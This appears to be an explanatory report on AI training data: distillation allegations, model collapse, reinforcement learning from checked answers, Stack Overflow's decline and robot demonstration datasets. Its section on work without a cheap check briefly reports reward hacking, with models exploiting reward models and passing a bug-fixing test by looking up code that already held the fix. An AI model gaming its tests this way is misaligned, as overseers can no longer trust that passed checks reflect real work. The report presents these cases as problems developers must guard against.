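Anthropic says some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. In other exchanges, Claude graded answers, a kind of AI feedback that can replace human preference labels. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

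Anthropic attributes the accounts to the three companies using IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, in some cases with supporting evidence from other firms. It expresses high confidence in this attribution, but its statement doesn't include the underlying records. Fortune (2026) describes the accusation as a violation of corporate law, whereas Anthropic's statement refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the three companies and uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips, which it supports.

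Even if all the exchanges took place as described, we wouldn't know how many the companies trained on or how much their models improved. The number of exchanges isn't enough to tell, because the amount of data used varies by training stage. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek would be a tiny part of a pretraining set, but more than ten times the 13,000 demonstrations OpenAI used in the first step of training InstructGPT. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture includes a set of 85,000 documents of Gemini reasoning.

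Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique that frontier developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Transformer suggests that a smaller company can in effect multiply its compute severalfold by training on a stronger model's outputs. It could get some of the benefit of human data the same way. MiniMax spent at most about $86 million on outside data in the first three quarters of 2025, but if it trained on Claude's outputs, as alleged, that limit doesn't include the expert work that had already gone into Claude.

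Distillation probably matters less for the most capable models, because they have no stronger model to learn from. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho makes this point but sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

### Model collapse

If each new model learns mainly from the previous one, errors can accumulate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes this as model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear early. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 pages for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those pages can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained only on that successor's output.

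Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the prediction of model collapse assumes developers throw away the old text. They argued that collapse can be avoided if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it.

Estimating an average shows why this helps. Each generation estimates the average from a set of $n$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$, then produces $n$ new measurements around its estimate. If every generation uses only the newest set, the variance of the estimate's error after $k$ generations is $k\sigma^2/n$. If it keeps all the earlier sets as well, each new error has less influence, and the variance is

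$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its starting value in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived a similar limit for linear regression, and the small language models in their experiments also avoided collapse when data accumulated.

However, no generation in this example is more accurate than the first. Keeping the human text prevents steady deterioration, but repeated generation adds no information about the world. To improve on the original data, a developer needs another source of information, such as a reliable check on the answers or new measurements.

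Results from actual pretraining are mixed. Kang and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 1% synthetic text could cause collapse in a small model trained on simple stories. Kang's team saw no such effect from rephrased pages at the scales they tested, but they saw some of the predicted deterioration from generated textbooks. They trained only one generation on synthetic text, so their results can't show what would happen after many.

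The method Gerstgrasser and colleagues propose for avoiding collapse requires a developer to keep a stock of human text, but not to add to it. Older archives are useful for this because people wrote nearly all of them. It is harder to tell which newer web pages a model wrote.

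## How far have AI systems improved without new human examples?

The clearest comparison of training with and without human examples comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its developers had first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself. In 2017 they introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started by playing at random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

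The match exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better neural network. When the team trained several networks on the same games, two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games.

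| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master used both human games and hand-designed features of the board, so the human games may not explain the whole difference, but leaving them out evidently did no lasting harm. Silver and colleagues also trained the same type of network only to predict expert moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

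### Why Go needed no human games

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network estimates the probability of playing each move, $p$, and the likely result of the game, $v$. A search procedure then uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and produces new move probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favour stronger moves. The program plays on in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

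$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small term that discourages large parameters. The sum has the same form as the error in distillation, with the search as the teacher. But this teacher gets better as the student does, because the next search uses the improved network.

People still supplied the rules, the scoring, the search method and the network design. The rules of Go describe the game completely, so a computer can simulate it perfectly, and the 40-day version played 29 million games against itself. Each game produced a correct result automatically, and the opponent was always about as strong as the program. Human games could only show the program which moves experts preferred, and the search soon found better ones. Hardly any paid work has rules that let a computer calculate what would have happened after a different decision.

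### Learning from checked answers

Mathematics and programming come closest to Go among the things language models do, because a program can often tell whether an answer is right. DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.
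3. The training procedure compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. It makes every token in the attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and every token in the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. The procedure never compares the reasoning with a person's, so nobody has to write any out.

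DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without demonstrations. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer, and accuracy jumped when the team doubled the maximum length late in training. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each question.

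The pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. This text included a lot of mathematics and code, along with some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. The reinforcement learning used about 88,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Programs generated some of the logic puzzles, but many other questions came from exams, competitions and bug reports on GitHub. Like the web text, most of these already existed.

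### Why DeepSeek added examples again

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore started training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To create these examples, it had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a more conversational style. Another model imitated those rewrites to produce more examples, which people then checked.

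DeepSeek next repeated the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. After that, it added a larger set of demonstrations, including general writing, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It published scores for each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reasoning RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
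| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The readable examples made the model worse at mathematics and science but much better at doing what users asked. Even the final model scored lower than R1-Zero on the science test. DeepSeek added the examples mainly to make the model a better product, and its results give little reason to think reasoning required them.

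### Models that write their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human-written problems. The same model invents programming tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. For a program that reverses words, for example, the model might have to work out that "tar" gives "rat", find an input that gives "rat", or write the program from several such pairs. Running the program in Python determines the right answer, so neither a person nor another model has to supply it.

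The model is also rewarded for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is $1-s$, except that there is no reward for a task it always or never solves. The reward is 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved seven times. This pushes the model towards tasks that are hard but possible. The only example the team supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

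The table compares the results with those of the starting models and of models trained on curated problems. The programming score is the average of three tests, the mathematics score is the average of six, and the overall score gives the two subjects equal weight.

| Starting model | Training problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
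| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-generated | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated programming problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-generated | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that self-generated tasks are a good substitute for curated ones, but not clearly a better one. When training started from ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, self-generated tasks led to a score 1.8 points lower than the curated mathematics problems did. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, self-generated tasks raised the overall score from 16.0 to 19.2, while curated problems raised it to 20.5. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best earlier one, but those two had different starting models.

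Larger starting models gained more. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The trend is encouraging for the method because these models are small by current standards, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate far.

### What each experiment removed

Claims that a model learned "without human data" can refer to the text behind the pretrained model, to the problems and answers used in reinforcement learning, or to new demonstrations and preference labels. The experiments differ in which of these they did without:

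| System | Pretraining on human text | Human-written problems and answers | New human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None, only rules and scoring | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly human-written | Many of about 88,000 questions | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Same as R1-Zero | Similar questions, plus general requests | Thousands that annotators rewrote or checked |
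| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | None in training, but all the tests | None |

All of the language models used pretraining. A Go program can learn from scratch because even a game of random moves has a winner, so its first game provides some information. A language model learning from scratch would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular five-token answer would be about 1 in $10^{25}$, and training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model already solves in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

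### Does the training create new abilities?

The method can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does, so it may just make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

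Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the pretrained or instruction-tuned models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but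 lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

A model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so the team read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Models distilled from a stronger teacher solved more problems than the pretrained model at every number of attempts. Distillation could bring in new ways of reasoning, which reinforcement learning apparently couldn't do.

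*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with even random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards seems not to have required that information.

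The review describes three explanations for gains from random rewards. The limits on how far each training step can change the model may favour habits it already has, such as reasoning in the form of code. The model may also have seen the test. It could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third explanation is that strong models can gain from random rewards even without these advantages. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are.

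Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and the benefit for Qwen largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The result depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, which suggests that the prompt brought out behaviour the model had already learned. A Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the training problems. The main comparison in *Absolute Zero* relies on Qwen models and has no version trained with random rewards.

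*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly taught a model to present its answers in the required format. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under grading that ignored format. In a related test, training corrected the model's answers to 29 problems, but the pretrained model could already solve all of them when given 64 attempts. Those problems came from GSM8K, which is too easy to show the limits of training.

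The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes opposing work in which long training on unfamiliar tasks led models to find new kinds of solutions. Two such studies, both cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), report that long training expands the range of problems a model can reason through, and that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a planned sequence of tasks. The survey concludes that training mostly sharpens a model's abilities on tasks it can already do, and may produce new abilities on tasks just beyond its reach.

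Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the original model would never succeed, however many attempts it had. By that standard, even AlphaGo Zero gained no new abilities from training, because its random starting network could in principle have produced any sequence of moves by chance. A limit of a few hundred attempts is more sensible, but then whether an ability counts as new depends on the length of the task. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will finish about once in a million tries. Raising the success rate per step to 95% lets it finish 36% of the time. In practice that is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step half the time.

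One researcher whom Barber and Denain consulted recommended including some tasks in training that the model never solves at first, because they can become learnable after it has practised on easier ones. The important limit for a developer is therefore how far a model can progress from easier tasks to harder ones, which tests of a single short training run can't establish. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, would overcome the limit they found.

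### Work without a cheap check

DeepSeek's round of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points but raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, by only 5.7. On ArenaHard, another general test, the score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Most of the later improvement on the general tests came after DeepSeek added general demonstrations and preference-based rewards.

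Developers can't simply extend the same training to writing. DeepSeek found that models learned to exploit reward models during long training, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another of its models, so this stage needed few new human preferences.

Even when a check exists, it may be too slow. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took a long time to run, and it reported no large improvement there over its earlier model. Checks can also be wrong. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that passed a bug-fixing task by looking up a later version of the code that contained the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of revision, so people still help design the tests even when nobody writes demonstrations.

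Training on one subject with checkable answers can considerably improve a model's performance in another. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on self-generated programming tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics average by 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 for models trained on curated programming problems, but most of those models started from a version already tuned to follow instructions, which had less room to improve. The two that started from the same Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-generated tasks still had a large advantage, but this is not evidence about fields such as legal advice, where no program can mark the answer.

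Demand for training tasks suggests that skills learned in one area have limited transfer to others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities, and demand has been growing for tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Developers would have little reason to buy these office tasks if practice on mathematics problems were enough to teach office work. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely learning from checked attempts will generalise. In biology, for example, checking an attempt may require a slow, expensive experiment whose result is itself uncertain.

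## Is the public supply of human answers and code shrinking?

AI developers got many practical problems with worked answers for free from public question-and-answer sites, especially Stack Overflow, which programmers have used since 2008. A user describes a real problem, often with the code and the error message, and other users post competing answers. Readers vote on the answers and later add comments when one fails on a newer version of the software. A single page can therefore contain a problem, several demonstrations of how to solve it, and votes that are close to the preference labels OpenAI had to pay contractors for when it built InstructGPT.

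The archive has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. If each post averages 300 tokens, they total 18 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the text that Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Losing new posts would hardly affect the total stock of text, so the site matters mostly because it covers problems that appear nowhere else.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and programmers soon began asking it questions they would otherwise have posted on Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measures the effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was likely to affect less. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so the comparison includes Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese site. It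 also includes two mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was still poor at mathematics.

They fitted this equation to the number of posts on site $p$ in week $t$:

$$\ln(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,T_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ reflects the usual size of each site and $\lambda_t$ reflects anything that affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. $T$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.163, which means that over six months Stack Overflow had on average $1-e^{-0.163}$, or 15%, fewer posts than expected from the other sites. By the end of April 2023 the gap had grown to about 25%. The average gap for questions alone was 10%, with weaker statistical support.

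The most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, lost the most activity. This fits the explanation that people left because ChatGPT answered their questions well, since it had more examples of these languages to learn from. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics chips, may have increased.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found a similar pattern using different methods. They predicted Stack Overflow's traffic from that of other popular websites and estimated that it lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%. Questions about self-contained coding topics, such as Python and CSS, fell sharply. Questions about Docker or Amazon's cloud services, where the answer often depends on a company's own set-up, fell less. They found no decline in Reddit's programming communities,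 which they attribute to stronger social ties there.

The two studies disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, and concluded that newer users were leaving. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that posts by first-time posters fell only 8%, compared with about 22% for users with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict, since someone who opened an account in 2012 and first posted in 2023 has an old account but counts as a new poster. The second study also included answers, and experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which the users with the highest reputations withdrew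 at an accelerating rate, so the site may not have lost only beginners.

### The counts to 2026

The fall during those first months was small next to what followed. PPC Land (2026) reports these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
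| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Users asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The October count was still incomplete, at 808, when CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026) appeared.

The database leaves out deleted questions, so the counts for the newest months will fall as more of their questions are deleted. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, but by August 2026 the count for that month had fallen 14% to 3,314. The apparent recovery from 1,076 questions in June to 1,442 in July may partly reflect the extra month in which users and moderators could delete June's questions. According to CNews, Stack Overflow switched off its automatic deletion of poorly rated questions in October, so later counts won't be strictly comparable with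 earlier ones.

### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Activity had been falling for years before ChatGPT, with the number of questions dropping by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If that rate had continued, users would have asked around 817,000 questions in 2025. They asked less than a seventh of that, so the earlier trend can't explain most of the later drop.

Moderation is a more serious rival explanation. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor, describes how moderators became stricter around 2014 and often closed newcomers' questions as duplicates within minutes. In 2018 a Stack Overflow executive publicly admitted that many people found the site hostile. In June 2023 the volunteer moderators went on strike after the company told them to stop flagging AI-generated posts.

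But the strike began after the periods covered in the two 2024 studies, so it can't explain their estimates. The earlier hostility can't easily explain a sudden drop in December 2022 either, although it probably made people more eager to leave once they had an alternative.

The causal evidence is much weaker after mid-2023. By then, chatbots had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the four comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. That is why del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their main analysis. AI probably explains most of the later decline too, but how much is uncertain. The decline may also cause further decline, because when fewer people visit, answering earns less recognition and questions are less likely to get good answers.

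A user quoted in Futurism's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow* argued that most problems are either easy, already answered, or too obscure for others to help with, which could explain some of the slow decline in questions before 2022. Exact duplicates can't explain much, however, since they make up only about 3% of posts by the estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

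In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, votes on new posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't removing only bad questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%, from 212,775 before ChatGPT to 157,187 after. These pages are probably the most useful for training, because the person who asked has chosen a solution.

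Over a longer period, the mix of questions shifted from basic to advanced. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic and intermediate questions disappeared mainly from topics with a large archive. The difficulty ratings are rough, since the four people who rated 324 questions to provide a standard for the model agreed unanimously on only 124. But the code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the result.

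Advanced questions became a larger share of the total, but their number probably fell. Han and colleagues found that after three years, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. If Python followed the same path, users asked only 20 questions for every 100 that the trend predicted. About 11 of those were advanced, compared with 15 before, and only 1 was basic, compared with 33. So the site lost nearly all its basic Python questions and perhaps a quarter of its advanced ones. Python declined more than many languages, so its actual loss of advanced questions was probably larger.

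Losing easy questions matters less for training than losing hard ones, because models already answer the easy ones well and the archive has millions of examples of them. Hard questions are more likely to contain something new.

### Who writes public code?

Public code needs a different measure, because the total can grow while people write less of it. Suppose programmers publish 100 million lines in one year, all written by people. Two years later they publish 150 million lines, but AI tools wrote 40% of them. The annual total has risen by half, but the number of lines written by people has fallen to 90 million.

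One way to estimate the AI-written share is to train a classifier on code of known origin and correct for its mistakes. If it flags a fraction $f$ of all new code, and would flag a fraction $h$ of AI-written code and $e$ of human code, the estimated share is

$$\frac{f-e}{h-e}$$

With $f = 35\%$, $h = 80\%$ and $e = 5\%$, the estimated AI-written share is 40%. If the classifier actually flags 10% of human code, the estimate drops to 36%. Both error rates can change as new models write in different styles and as people pick up habits from AI suggestions. Code that a model drafts and a person rewrites doesn't clearly belong to either group.

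Surveys avoid this problem, but they measure developers' use of AI rather than the amount of code it writes. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Respondents chose to take part, and much of their code is private, so neither figure can be used as the share of public code that AI wrote. But the figures make it very likely that growth in repositories now overstates growth in human-written code.

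AI-written code can still contain some human input. For example, a programmer might test three versions of a model's code, reject two and publish the third. The published code then reflects the programmer's judgment, but the repository usually shows only the third version, so training data taken from it doesn't include the two rejections.

### Wikipedia and access to archives

Most of the evidence on Wikipedia is about readers. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell 8% in a year, although total visits rose because crawler traffic more than offset the loss. Han and colleagues cite research in which growth in both views and edits stagnated, especially for content that AI models could readily provide. These changes are far milder than Stack Overflow's decline, and slower growth in edits doesn't mean that Wikipedia is shrinking.

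Developers can also lose access to text that people are still writing. A website's owner can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, block them, or demand payment. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had trained on its content without permission. According to PPC Land, Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. A company that can afford a licence keeps its access, while a smaller developer or an open project may lose it.

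Stack Overflow has less power to charge because its users publish under Creative Commons licences, which let others copy the posts if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. It still made a deal with OpenAI in 2024 and sells access to its archive. Stack Overflow can earn money from old posts this way without getting any new ones. Burtch and colleagues warn that falling contributions could undermine these long-term deals.

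### Questions that move into private chats

People who stop posting on a public site still have problems to solve. Many now describe them to a chatbot or a coding tool, and the company that runs it may be able to train on the conversation. The resulting record differs from a public answer in several ways:

| | Public question and answer | Private conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Cut down so that strangers can understand it | Often includes the user's own files |
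| Answer | From one or more people | From a model |
| Evidence that it works | Votes, acceptance and comments | The user's next message, or tests that a coding tool runs |
| Later corrections | Anyone can add them for years | Usually none |
| Access for training | Open to many developers | Mostly limited to one company |

For some purposes, the private record is better than the public one. A coding session can include the whole project, each failed attempt and a final test that passes, which is close to a ready-made task for reinforcement learning. Private records also show what people want help with today.

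Private conversations with a model are a worse source of expert knowledge than public answers. On Stack Overflow, the person with the problem got an answer from someone who knew more. In a chat, the answer comes from the model, so the conversation adds expertise only if the user corrects the model or explains what worked. If the user copies a wrong answer and closes the window, the conversation contains no sign that the answer was wrong.

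This shift also favours companies that already have many users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that a leading company can learn from its own users' conversations while its competitors have less and less public material to learn from. The total amount of human input could therefore grow even as the public supply shrinks.

### Learning about new tools

The existing archive remains useful for topics that change slowly, such as how to write a loop or search text. It has gaps on software released after most people stopped posting, but developers have other ways to learn about that software. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents had learned a new coding skill or language that year. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that 58.9% named technical documentation as a way they learned, 52.7% AI coding tools and 33.8% Stack Overflow.

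Models can read the documentation too, and a coding tool can install a new library, run it and check the errors. That may be enough for ordinary use, but documentation describes how software should behave, and many problems appear only when people combine it with other software. Suppose a new database library crashes with one driver unless the user changes an obscure setting. In 2015 the first person to work this out might have posted the solution publicly, where thousands could find it. Today a hundred programmers may each solve the problem in a private chat, and other companies can't train their models on those chats.

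People still have a reason to post about topics that models handle badly. Activity fell less for niche programming languages, and the share of Python questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.150% after ChatGPT's release. If AI tools fail on new software, people could in principle return to public forums, but experts would still have to be there to answer. With fewer than 1,500 questions a month on the forum across all of programming, few new tools can get more than a handful. None of these studies tested whether models have become worse at helping with new software as a result.

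## How far is robot learning limited by human demonstrations?

Robot developers never had a public archive like the one programmers built on Stack Overflow. Robots that handle objects mostly learn from recordings, and for years people made these by teleoperation, steering a robot through a task while a computer logged camera images and joint positions. As Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, each moment of a recording becomes a training example that pairs an observation (the images and joint positions) with the action the robot took next. The model predicts an action $\hat a$ from the observation, and training reduces the difference between $\hat a$ and the real action $a$, measured for instance by the squared error $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$.

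Researchers call this behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a model learns by copying an expert. The trained model, called a policy, then controls the robot by repeatedly processing observations of the scene and choosing the next action.

Teleoperated recordings suit the robot well because they come from the same machine. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

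A language model can train on a web page as it is, because each word is already an example of what to write next. A cooking video shows what the cook's hands did, but it doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need or how hard the cook gripped the knife. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of video. Software can only roughly track the hands and objects in these videos, and he doesn't expect it to recover precise finger movements in the foreseeable future. Factories run thousands of robots around the clock, but they save little of the data, and most of the robots repeat the same few movements.

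### The size of robot datasets

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project involving 21 institutions, combined over a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 types of robot. If the attempts lasted 30 seconds on average, they would total about 8,300 hours. The company Physical Intelligence collected 10,000 hours of demonstrations for its model π0, according to Label Studio, which makes data-labelling software.

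Later datasets are far larger. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by 10,000 hours a week. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims over a million hours for its model DYNA-2. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that Nvidia used 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation for GR00T 2.

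| Dataset or model | Date | Size | Mainly records | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | Over 1 million attempts | Robots | Published dataset |
| π0 | 2024 | 10,000 hours | Demonstrations | Second-hand report |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 hours | People | Company claim |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | People | Company claim |
| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | Over 1 million hours | People | Press release |
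| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | 436,000 hours | People | Company claim, part of the data released |

Almost all of the growth came from recording people instead of robots. Generalist later explained that the training data for both its base models came from devices worn by people and included no robot data. Its original announcement had left this unclear, describing "real-world manipulation trajectories" and mentioning robots among its collection equipment. Teleoperation makes up about 5% of the hours of training data for GR00T 2.

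Outsiders can examine only some of this data. O’Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that Nvidia released 100,000 hours from an internal collection of a million. The released data includes head and hand tracking and written descriptions.

### More places or more demonstrations?

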